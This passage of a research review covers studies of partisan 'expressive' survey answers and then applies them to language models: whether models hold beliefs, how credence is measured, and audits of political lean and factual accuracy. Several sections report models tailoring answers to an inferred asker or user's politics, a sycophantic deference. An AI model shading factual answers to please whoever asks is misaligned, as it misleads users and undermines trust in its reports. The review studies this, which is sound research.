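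Finally, Graham and Yair offered bets. They couldn't pay people for the right answer about fraud, because respondents might not accept the researchers' verdict. But supporters of the fraud claim were predicting that evidence of fraud would soon return Trump to power, and that could be checked later. In November 2020, Republicans first said who would be president on January 21, 2021, then chose between two tickets for a $100 drawing, one that could win if Trump was president that day and one that could win if Biden was. In July 2021, the researchers asked whether Trump would be restored to office by the end of August, and this time they randomly assigned some respondents to answer by choosing a ticket for a $500 drawing.

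| Prediction by Republicans | Without a bet | With a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Trump will be president on January 21, 2021 | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Trump will return to office by the end of August 2021 | 14.9% | 14.5% |

Graham and Yair conclude that about 80% of the Republicans who made the first prediction were sincere, and more than 90% of those who made the second. These estimates are probably too high. In July, 7.6% of Democrats also predicted Trump's return without a bet, and 8.3% did with one. Many of them were probably not paying attention, and a bet doesn't change careless answers any more than it changes sincere ones. The stakes were also low, since a ticket was worth about 10 cents on average if everyone had the same chance. Even so, if many Republicans had known that Trump was not coming back, one would expect the bet to cause more than a 0.4-point drop. A sincere believer in fraud could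 also doubt that the courts would act, so the bets test a related belief rather than belief in fraud itself.

The researchers also checked whether people gave the same answers when asked again. About half of the Republicans who endorsed the fraud claim said it was "definitely" true, which counts as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other half said "probably", which counts as 0.75. In a follow-up survey, the "definitely" group averaged 0.91 and the "probably" group averaged 0.63. Republicans who had been certain that millions of illegal votes were cast in 2016 averaged only 0.64 when asked again, though that figure comes from a different survey with different timing.

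If respondents had improvised their answers from whatever came to mind, those answers should have varied more than the 0.91 suggests. Stable answers could still be cheerleading, since a loyal supporter can repeat a claim every month without believing it, but the requests, the list experiment and the July bet gave little sign of that. At least half of those who endorsed the claim therefore seem to have believed it firmly, or at least more firmly than people believe most political falsehoods.

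### Whether insincerity would change anything

In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman reviewed 12 articles, seven of which used payment. They accept that some partisans misreport and that wanting to show loyalty can outweigh wanting to answer honestly. They also define an expressive answer more strictly than this report does, requiring it to be insincere. Someone may adopt a belief because it suits his identity and still hold it sincerely, in which case his answer isn't expressive by their definition.

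Malka and Adelman reject the idea that many people misreport their beliefs on matters the parties are fighting over. The main payment experiments mostly asked about topics such as the cost of servicing the national debt, on which the parties' supporters differed by only 9 to 15 percentage points without incentives. Incentives had little effect when a question named President Bush, and asking respondents to be accurate did not significantly reduce the partisan gap in the first experiment by Bullock and colleagues.

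One result in their own review weakens this objection. Bullock and colleagues later asked about the change in unemployment during Obama's first term, and Democrats' and Republicans' answers differed by 36.6% of the scale. Paying for correct answers reduced the gap to 23.4%, and also paying for "don't know" reduced it to 14.4%. The first reduction is only marginally significant, but if the estimates are right, incentives can have a large effect on a question that the parties do fight over.

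Malka and Adelman's other argument, that factual claims are interchangeable justifications for party loyalty, doesn't depend on how many people misreport. If Dale, the imaginary Republican who knew that unemployment had fallen but said otherwise, were made to admit the truth, he could say that the Federal Reserve deserved the credit, or that immigration mattered more, and then vote as before. Malka and Adelman similarly say that Trump supporters who call the 2020 election stolen without believing it would still act on the loyalty that made them say it.

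Prior and colleagues are more hopeful and think people can still base their votes on facts they hide from pollsters. Bullock and colleagues add that people who know they are ignorant may be easier to inform, which could change their votes. Both claims are plausible, but neither group followed people to see whether hidden knowledge changed how they voted.

The 44-study reanalysis suggests a more modest reply, that a measure of belief should be judged by how well it captures what people believe. Someone who doesn't think the election was stolen should not count as a believer just because he marches with people who do. Unpaid answers may predict votes better than paid ones without being better measures of belief. Malka and Adelman could be right about how Dale will vote even if his survey answer misstates what he thinks.

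### How questions create gaps

Some of the measured partisan gap comes from how pollsters write and score their questions. *A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) cites an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered a "don't know" option and about half gave only two possible answers. People who don't know the answer have to guess in such polls, and an easy way to guess is to pick the answer that suits their party.

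To test this, Shen and colleagues recruited 1,253 people on Mechanical Turk in 2017 and asked nine questions on topics such as Obama's birthplace and global warming. They measured how much likelier people were to answer correctly when the truth suited their party, and randomly varied the format:

| Format | Partisan gap |
|---|---|
| No "don't know"; background facts; a note that some people believe the false claim | 35 points |
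| No "don't know"; background facts | 38 points |
| "Don't know" offered; guessing discouraged; background facts | 21 points |
| "Don't know" offered; guessing discouraged | 22 points |

The third format, which offered a "don't know" option and discouraged guessing, had a gap 40% smaller than the first. Because that format made both changes together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Shen and colleagues then tried stricter scoring. Another group rated each claim from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true), and only complete confidence in the right answer counted as knowledge. This halved the remaining gap, from 22 points to about 11. But strict scoring can also narrow a gap because so few people meet the standard that both groups score near zero. In a second survey, it reduced the gap on three of four questions from about 9 points to 2 or less, but the share of people counted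 as knowing an unwelcome truth on those questions also fell, from about 20% to 1% or less.

In their most revealing experiment, the survey company YouGov asked 2,000 Americans in July 2012 how unemployment had changed since the 2010 midterm elections. The two versions of the question differed in one clause, which reminded some people that Republicans had regained control of Congress in those elections and others that Democrats had kept control of the Senate. The partisan gap in correct answers was 4 points with the Republican reminder and 20 with the Democratic one. In a telephone survey in Texas, the gaps were 9 and 28 points. If people had been reporting figures they remembered, which reminder they read or heard should have made no difference.

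Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the inflated gap comes from partisan guessing by people who don't know the answer. The "don't know" result is stronger evidence for this than the reminders, which can't establish it alone because they also give informed people a reason to cheer. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell and wants to criticize Obama has little reason to choose "don't know", but someone who doesn't know the answer has good reason to. Still, asking people not to guess may also make a survey feel more like a test, which alone could discourage cheerleading.

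The choice of questions also affects the size of the measured partisan gap. Roush and Sood (2023), in *A Gap in Our Understanding?*, found an average gap of only 6.5 percentage points, and about 30% of the gaps ran opposite to the expected direction. Gaps were larger when the response options were vague, perhaps because two people who know the same figure can disagree about whether it counts as "somewhat better".

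### Combining the tests

Across all methods, the treatments in the 44-study reanalysis reduced the partisan gap by about a quarter. Payment reduced it by about 6% of the response scale, and requests for honesty by about 2%. No list experiment found clear evidence of expressive responding. PsyPost quotes Graham as saying that about 40% of the published estimates in this field show no effect, and that there are probably more unpublished null results.

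These figures don't reliably rank the methods, because each method tends to be used on a different subject. Researchers have mostly paid for answers about the economy, asked for honesty about rumors, and used photographs only for the inauguration crowds. Only eight of the 44 studies used more than one technique, and half of those combined versions of the same one. A weak result for honesty requests may mean that the requests have little effect, or that people who repeat rumors believe them.

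Even on a single subject, one method would not be enough. The four Trump voters from the start of this report all said that unemployment had risen under Obama. If each acted purely from the motive described there, three of the methods would affect their answers as follows:

| Why the voter says "rose" | Payment offered before the question | Payment mentioned after reading it | Unpaid "don't know" option |
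|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it | Still "rose" | Still "rose" | Still "rose" |
| Has no idea and recalls only bad news | May change | Mostly still "rose" | "Don't know" |
| Has no idea and relies on a rule of thumb | Still "rose" | Still "rose" | "Don't know" |
| Knows better but won't credit Obama | "Fell" | "Fell" | Still "rose" |

Payment offered in advance may change the answers of both the second voter and the fourth, so it can't separate congenial inference from misreporting. A "don't know" option doesn't separate the believer from the cheerleader. An experiment could distinguish all four patterns by randomly assigning both treatments, separately and together, to people answering the same question. Mentioning payment late would help check for misreporting, but only on the first question in a survey, because after that respondents know they will be paid.

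## What belief and expression could mean in a language model

The survey experiments test whether respondents' answers match their beliefs, on the assumption that respondents have beliefs or can at least form them. Dale, who thinks unemployment fell but says it rose, counts as insincere because he would bet against what he says. Saying that a language model answers as Dale does requires knowing what would count as the model's belief. Philosophers have proposed several candidates, and some think that nothing in a model would count.

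### Beliefs as marks of truth inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, start from the failure of the usual tests. An experimenter can promise a model a dollar for a correct answer, or money according to its Brier score, but the model can't receive the money and may have no use for it. On the other hand, researchers can inspect every number a model computes. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some pattern in the model's activity that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

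- *Accuracy.* It marks claims correctly where we already expect the model to know the answer, such as whether Paris is in France.
- *Coherence.* It respects logic and ignores wording. If it marks "unemployment rose" as true, it marks "unemployment did not rise" as false.
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and unemployment.
- *Use.* The model relies on it. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day. If researchers reverse the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" and the model recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the mark.

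The accuracy requirement is hard to apply to contested facts. Official statistics may supply the right answer, but they don't show whether the model believes it. Researchers therefore have to develop a measure of belief on undisputed claims and then apply it to disputed ones. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that many other properties coincide with truth on undisputed claims, such as being believed by most Westerners. Agreement with what most Democrats would say is another such property. Democrats and Republicans agree that Paris is in France, so a representation of what Democrats say would pass every test on undisputed claims, be fairly coherent, and go wrong only where the parties disagree.

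The marks can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a pattern in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to basic questions, even under a prompt to answer everything backwards. They then gave the model the script of a conversation in which a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Answers to the basic questions kept their marks, but the pattern reversed on questions about the conversation's subject, so false answers were marked as true. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief must be over time. If a representation can meet all four of their requirements at the start of a conversation and reverse a few replies later, a claim that the model believes *p* must specify the point in the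 conversation to which it applies.

### Beliefs as whatever predicts behavior

We can say what Dale believes without a brain scan. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief require no particular internal representation. One such account is *interpretationism*, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well.

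One objection to this view is that it attributes beliefs too easily. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that a view of this kind credits AI systems with mental states they don't have, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that it is compatible with very simple creatures having beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give a mathematical version of the problem, which is that if any rule may connect a belief to behavior, a single number can encode any behavior. For instance, a "credence" of 0.7100101 could explain a model's answers perfectly if its digits listed which questions got a "yes".

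Smolin and Wilder therefore allow only rules under which a model is more likely to act on something the more strongly it believes it is true. Under that restriction, one inferred number per case predicted capable models' responses to many different prompts. But their tasks, such as deciding which patients to screen for kidney disease, gave the models little occasion for partisan answers.

Interpretationism suits contested facts surprisingly well, because sincerity already depends on what a speaker would do if only being right mattered. But it is hard to decide which behavior to count. When someone asks about Obama, a model might answer that unemployment rose, yet use the correct falling figures in a budget forecast. If all its behavior counts equally, there may be no belief that explains both. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein accordingly treat dispositions to act separately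 from representation. They think models meet key conditions for representing the world, but find the evidence about action less decisive.

### Measuring how confident a model is

A model that has beliefs may hold them with more or less confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it plausible that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but doubt that the usual techniques reveal them.

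The simplest technique is to ask the model how sure it is. Its reply comes from a random draw among possible next words, so it might say 75% once and 90% the next time. A model could also sound well calibrated merely by imitating a person who is.

Researchers can instead ask the question 100 times and count the answers, but the count depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the model favors its most likely words. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" rises to about 0.84, and at 2 it falls to about 0.60, though the model itself has not changed. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1, with no words excluded from sampling, avoids this distortion. But they see no established reason why the frequencies should track a degree of belief.

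The remaining technique reads the probabilities of the words directly. A natural formula is

credence = *P*(words meaning yes) / [*P*(words meaning yes) + *P*(words meaning no)].

Measuring a model's credence by the probability it gives to "yes" leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one credence. The measured credence also changes when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

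Rewording a question changes people's answers too, as YouGov's question about unemployment showed, but that doesn't prove they have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder reason similarly about models, treating each reply as a noisy measurement of an underlying belief, so no single formula has to be exact. This works well if the errors in different prompts are unrelated. But if every prompt that mentions Obama triggers the same partisan habit, the errors all go in the same direction and combining the replies won't remove them.

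### Role-play without a believer

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to look for a model's own beliefs, because it has none. They say a base model can produce any number of characters, which can have beliefs as people in a novel can, but isn't a character itself. They illustrate this with twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, gives up, and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits its earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one. Shanahan and colleagues say that it doesn't choose a character either, and that the conversation only narrows the range of characters it might be playing.

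One argument for such views is that a language model only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet they came to track the truth in some areas.

Experimental evidence also counts against the idea that a model is only its current role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They measured how the model internally represented false claims the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible ether. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Prompting made the model speak in character but changed its internal representation of the claims little. Training it on 300 in-character answers raised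 the claims' scores by only 0.05.

A more thorough method also trained the model on the character's worldview and on descriptions of itself in character. That raised the false claims' scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims against a challenge 62% of the time, up from 14% after the lighter training. So a model can express a role's claims while its internal estimate differs, but the role can also begin to change that estimate. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their measure may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their result for prompting is also hard to reconcile with the reversals in Gemma. The two studies used different models and kinds of role-play, and neither explains the discrepancy.

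Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and say the effect of later training is unclear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that models lack the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. If they are right, a chatbot that writes "unemployment rose" has made no claim, sincere or otherwise. Readers will still take it as a claim, and they can check it against the official figures. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, calls models' belief-like states "quasi-beliefs", which lets researchers study them without first settling whether they are real beliefs.

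### How a slant can arise without a motive

Role-play explains how a model could learn to give expressive answers without wanting to support anyone, even if one rejects it as a theory of mind. A text predictor has to allow for the different people who might have written the next line, including partisans.

Take an invented case. A base model sees the question "Did unemployment rise under Obama?" and has to predict whether the next word is "yes" or "no". In a forum thread, it gives a weight of 0.4 to the writer being a critic of Obama, 0.4 to a supporter and 0.2 to a labor economist. These writers say "yes" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.05. The prediction is the weighted average:

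| Writer | Chance of "yes" | Weight in a forum thread | Contribution | Weight in a statistical report | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic of Obama | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Supporter of Obama | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Labor economist | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Prediction | | | **0.45** | | **0.10** |

No writer in the example says "yes" 45% of the time or thinks there is a 45% chance that unemployment rose. If the same question appears in a statistical report, the weights shift to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, and the prediction falls to 0.10. The prediction changes only because the model's estimate of who is writing has changed, since the model has no new information about the labor market.

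A single phrase can also shift the weights. Suppose critics use "job-killing" in 10% of their posts and the other two groups use it in 1% of theirs. If the phrase appears in the thread, the weight on a critic rises from 0.4 to about 0.87, and the probability of "yes" rises from 0.45 to 0.80.

All these numbers can be excellent predictions of what someone will write. The usual penalty in pre-training is a proper scoring rule, so if 45% of such threads continue with "yes", a model does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.45. But a base model can be perfectly calibrated about what people write while its output is a poor guide to unemployment.

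The prediction also doesn't distinguish between the writers' motives. Some of the critics who say "yes" believe it, like Frank, and others are cheering for their side, like Dale, but the model needs only their combined frequency to predict the answer. It has learned to answer as the cheering critics do without having their partisan reason for doing so.

A model that imitates a mix of confident speakers can look just like one that is uncertain, since both could produce "yes" in 45 answers out of 100. When the context makes clear who is speaking, the first model's probability of "yes" moves to about 0.9, 0.2 or 0.05, depending on the speaker, while a model that was unsure about unemployment itself should stay close to 0.45 for any speaker who is only trying to be right.

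### Who would hold the belief

Post-training changes the weights roughly as the statistical report does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe it as shifting a model's repertoire of personas towards a helpful assistant. They object to treating the assistant as one passing role among thousands, because models return to it by default and leave it mainly under pressure from the conversation. But the assistant need not resemble the labor economist. If raters preferred answers that flattered one party, post-training could instead move the weights towards a partisan.

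The base model is a poor candidate for what holds a belief, since it will give opposite answers when continuing a critic's post and a government table. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive replies in a conversation may come from servers in different states, and one chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers argues that users talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread. Beckmann and Butlin favor the model as it runs in one conversation, but take seriously two alternatives that follow the persona instead.

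On one of these views, a conversation whose persona changes contains two minds, one after the other. A problem with this view is that the second mind would start with access to the first one's thoughts. On the other view, the same mind reappears wherever the same persona is active, even in separate conversations.

Whether an answer counts as insincere depends on what we take the believer to be. Suppose a user argues for an hour that unemployment rose under Obama, and the chatbot comes to agree. If the believer is the assistant persona across all conversations, this looks like a departure from its usual view, which a fresh conversation will show. If the believer exists only in this conversation, it may have changed its mind. Lampinen and colleagues found a case that is hard to reconcile with a single believer. When Gemma processed a scripted debate between two copies of a language model about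 whether they were conscious, its internal representations of what was true on that subject flipped back and forth depending on which side was speaking.

On contested facts, the most useful place to look for a model's beliefs is in the assistant persona's answers across many fresh conversations, because most users consult that persona. This practical choice leaves the philosophical dispute open. A partisan forum post written by the same model is weak evidence of the assistant's view, unless the assistant gives the same answer without being asked to play a part.

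### Six explanations of a slanted answer

Suppose an assistant's answer to a contested question lies closer to what one party's supporters say. At least six things could produce it:

| Explanation | Where the answer comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated belief | A good estimate, on a question where the evidence favors one side | The same answer for every user and task, with no partisan lean in the errors |
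| Sincere but miscalibrated belief | A stable estimate that is wrong or overconfident | The same answer for every user and task, with errors that lean towards one party |
| Partisan voice learned from text | Wording that makes a partisan speaker more likely | Less slant when the question reads like an official document, and better figures in tasks without political cues |
| Deference to the user | A tendency to agree with whoever is asking | A slant that reverses with the user's politics and disappears when the user gives no hint of them |
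| Trained suppression | Post-training that discouraged an answer the model could otherwise give | An evasion or slant that the base model lacks, limited to certain topics, with the missing answer turning up in indirect tasks |
| No stable belief | Chance and incidental wording | Answers that change on repetition or rewording and don't fit together across tasks |

Shanahan and colleagues offer a simpler version of this sorting for false answers, which is to ask the same question several times. A chatbot that is making things up will give very different replies each time. One with outdated information will repeat itself, as when a model trained before the 2022 World Cup keeps naming France as champions. One playing a deceiver may also repeat itself, but will give different answers to users who know different things. Repetition is less useful for sorting slanted answers, because a strong partisan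 cue can make a model use a learned voice as consistently as if it held a belief, and a mixture of voices can make its answers vary as much as if it held none.

A single question is not enough to distinguish the two kinds of stable belief, because a correct answer may also happen to favor one party. Distinguishing them requires checking the model's calibration over many questions, separately for the claims that favor each party.

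A learned voice and deference are easy to confuse when a user is partisan, because the model could be continuing her style or trying to please her. They lead to different answers if a user says she is a Democrat and pastes in a Republican's post for checking. Deference pushes the model toward the Democratic answer, while a voice picked up from the post pushes it toward the Republican one. Suppression can also resemble a learned voice, since in either case the model may not give a better figure that it uses elsewhere. A voice learned in pre-training should already be present in the base model, whereas suppression should appear only after post-training.

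Training a language model to express a belief may also lead it to hold that belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained ten models, each on the immediate reactions of someone with one core belief about themselves, such as being worthless. Each model then chose the belief behind its training text more often at every level the researchers had not trained, by 14 to 24 percentage points. Learning only the wording should have shifted those responses in no particular direction, and learning a generally negative tone should have made all the negative beliefs more common together. Beliefs about oneself are very different from beliefs about facts such as the unemployment rate. But if contested facts work similarly, a model trained on enough partisan reactions to the news could come to sincerely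 hold the partisans' mistaken view of the economy, which it had at first only expressed.

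## What models answer by default on contested facts

The simplest way to find out what a model says about a contested fact is to ask it without assigning a persona or mentioning the user's politics. Researchers have published many such audits, but most cover opinions on policy. Only a few cover political facts, and those seldom record which party a wrong answer favors.

### Why a lean in opinions is not a lean in facts

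The opinion audits mostly agree. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two political questionnaires and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys of Americans. All six models leaned left on both questionnaires. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57% to 63% of the Pew questions, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

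Models also take sides when people ask them for help with writing. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, had eight models from 2024 write essays, blog posts and songs about 212 political issues, which the prompts described neutrally. GPT-4o mini took a consistent position on 180 of the issues, and on 111 of those it was for or against rather than neutral. On the 20 issues for which the researchers compared models with American voters, every model was closer to Democrats. In a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics (described in Harrison 2025).

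A lean in models' opinions doesn't show that they get facts wrong in the Democrats' favor. An economist can support a higher minimum wage and still report the unemployment rate correctly under every president. The strong partisans in Bartels's 1988 survey must have disagreed about many policies, yet they agreed closely about what had happened to defense spending. One-sided training text could cause both an opinion lean and a factual one, so finding the first is a reason to look for the second, but not a substitute for testing models' factual answers.

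Auditors usually score a model's political lean by comparing its answers with those of each party's voters. If they applied this method to facts, it could not separate accuracy from partisanship. Most Clinton voters said, correctly, that unemployment had fallen under Obama, so a model that gave the correct answer would be scored as leaning towards the Democrats.

The default prompt may also not be neutral. Törnberg and Schimmel took 30 of the most divisive Pew questions and asked models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear". The prompt gave no hint of who that was, but the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. Asked to describe the person, they described a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that models' accounts of themselves can be wrong, but the models' answers did move sharply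 to the right when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Some of what looks like a model's own view may therefore be tailored to an assumed researcher or academic.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) takes the number of papers reporting a left lean as convincing evidence that it exists. Törnberg and Schimmel also accept that the lean exists under default prompts. But if models treat most audits as academic surveys, those audits share the same distortion, and running more of them won't remove it.

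### How accurately models judge political claims

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) provides recent figures on accuracy. The study mainly tested whether models doubt a social-media post more when its author has a lower-status job, but it also included posts with no information about the author. In October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki asked seven commercial models whether each of 800 claims was true or false. The American fact-checking organization PolitiFact had already rated the claims.

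Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims it judged true and the share of false claims it judged false. Guessing scores 0.5. The models ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran with reasoning turned off or set low, so these scores are not the best they can do.

The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, erred mostly by rejecting true claims. They called 68% to 70% of the true claims false, but they must have judged more than 90% of the false claims correctly to reach their overall scores.

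A model that rejects many true claims but accepts few false ones can look partisan when it isn't. Suppose a model rejects 70% of true claims and accepts 6% of false ones, regardless of which party they favor. If 60% of the Democratic-friendly claims in a test are true, but only 40% of the Republican-friendly ones are, the model will get 44% of the Democratic-friendly claims wrong and 32% of the Republican-friendly ones. To detect partisan bias, researchers have to compare the model's error rates across parties separately for true and false claims. AlDahoul and Zaki do not report their results by the party a claim favors.

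The same difficulty affects evidence from real use. AlDahoul and Zaki cite a 2025 study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which found that AI assistants on social media rate posts by Republicans as less accurate. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the assistants are biased against Republicans or the Republican posts that users asked them to check were less accurate.

### Loaded questions about German parties

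A model can know a fact and still fail to use it when a question takes the opposite for granted. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested this on German parties' positions. Before the 2024 European election, the parties stated whether they agreed with 38 claims, for example that there should be permanent border controls between EU countries. This gave the researchers a correct answer for each party and claim.

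The researchers asked some questions directly, in a version where the right answer was yes and a version where it was no. They also asked loaded questions that presupposed something false, which a good reply would correct. For example, they asked whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, when the AfD, a far-right party, supports such controls.

| Model | Direct questions right when the answer was yes | Direct questions right when it was no | False premise rejected | False premise accepted |
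|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 20.7% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 10.4% | 64.1% |

The remaining replies to loaded questions were too vague to classify. GPT-4o and Mistral did much better when the right answer was yes. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this pattern to people's reluctance to contradict each other.

The researchers then tested whether knowledge explained the rejections. They asked each model each direct question three times, so a model could give up to six correct replies about a fact. They counted six correct replies as strong knowledge and two or three as weak knowledge. They also asked each loaded question three times, giving two points for rejecting the premise, one for a vague reply and none for accepting the premise.

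GPT-4o's scores on the loaded questions depended a good deal on its knowledge. It earned the full six points on 53% of them when its knowledge was strong, but when its knowledge was weak, its most common score was zero, on 41%. Questions about the AfD were an exception. Even with weak knowledge, GPT-4o mostly rejected false premises about the party and earned all six points on a quarter of those questions. If it rejected a premise only because it knew it was false, its rejections should also have risen steadily from weak to moderate knowledge, but they didn't.

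GPT-4o may therefore have contradicted statements about the AfD for some reason other than knowledge. It could have been following an expressive habit that happened to produce correct answers, like a Clinton voter who guessed right about unemployment.

Lachenmaier and colleagues are cautious about calling this political bias. When GPT-4o's knowledge was strong, it gave full rejections on 57% of the questions about the AfD and 52% of those about Die Linke, a left-wing party. GPT-4o may have learned from people to challenge statements about controversial parties in general.

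The measure of knowledge is also doubtful. A model that says yes to everything gets three of the six direct questions right, so it is rated as having weak knowledge even if it knows the party's position. GPT-4o tends to agree, so it may have known the AfD's position better than the measure suggests in some of the cases rated weak.

Loaded questions with true premises could help show whether GPT-4o habitually contradicted statements about the AfD. If it did, it should have rejected some true ones as well. Lachenmaier and colleagues collected answers to such questions but did not analyze them.

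Newer models do better when the prompt includes the facts. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash a passage stating a party's position and asked what the position was. They scored the replies for accuracy, neutral tone and appropriate certainty. When the passage was clear, scores for the German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%.

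Differences between parties grew when the researchers removed the relevant passage. GPT-5.4 then always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Claude was right in 93% of its answers from memory and Qwen in 79%. Qwen answered from memory especially often for Die Linke, whose score fell 28 points below the other parties'.

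The party's name also affected the wording, even when the evidence stayed the same. All three models softened some parties' rhetoric more than others', especially that of the AfD and Die Linke. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Party A", GPT-5.4 softened the language less, most noticeably for the AfD. This is a difference in tone rather than accuracy.

### Does training for truth produce a left lean?

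*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) raises the possibility that a political lean comes from accuracy itself. The researchers trained reward models, which are programs that score replies during post-training so that developers can push a model towards the high-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements about topics such as science and everyday facts. They then used these reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair containing one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection.

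Political content in the training data could explain the pattern, so Fulay and colleagues searched for it, found it in about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also tested whether wording could explain the pattern, since false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words like "not". A simple model based only on sequences of up to three words reproduced the pattern on one dataset, which other language models had written, but not on the remaining three.

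Another possibility is that left-leaning positions fit the facts better. If so, we would expect the lean to be largest where the scientific evidence is clearest. But in the researchers' regression, it was more than three times as large on labor unions as on climate change. On taxation and the death penalty, the reward models preferred the conservative statements. The political statements were also largely opinions, so preferring one side doesn't show that a model is right or wrong about the facts.

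The remaining explanation is that the model may have learned during pre-training that careful factual writing and left-leaning writing often come from the same sorts of people. Rewarding it for careful factual writing could then also reinforce left-leaning writing, much as a statistical report made the labor economist more likely in the earlier example. The test of three-word runs would not detect an association this subtle.

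Later work on training data is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found 1.66 to 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the collections it examined. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with the models' positions. But eight issues is a small sample, and counting left-leaning documents doesn't show whether they are more factual than right-leaning ones. Fulay and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that base models leaned right and moved left only after further training, which pre-training text alone can't easily explain.

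An association is still the most plausible of these readings. If it is correct, a model could give the left-leaning answer to a factual question because it sounds like something an expert would write, even when experts say otherwise.

### Overconfidence and guessing

A wrong answer does less harm if the model says it is unsure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, using KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized them. Five models answered yes or no and gave a number for their confidence. They were right 64% to 69% of the time.

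Nel reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5, the smallest gap of the five models, and almost 40 points for GPT-5.2. The second figure is probably much too high. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once. If all its numbers were probabilities of "yes", it was predicting "yes" almost every time and would have been right in about 40% of cases, the share in which "yes" was correct. But it was right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and given its confidence in "no", which the scoring treated as confidence in "yes".

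A safer measure is how often a model's chosen answer was wrong when it gave a number above 90. In those cases the five models were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, while a well-calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time. So the models seem to have been overconfident, though by less than Nel's headline figures suggest.

KalshiBench included 79 questions about politics and elections, but Nel breaks down the results by subject, not by which party an answer would please. Peters and colleagues compare parties, but they group results by the party a question was about. Neither study can show whether a model is more overconfident when its answer pleases Democrats or Republicans. KalshiBench would also be too small to show this, because with 25 questions per party, a measured accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about ±18 points.

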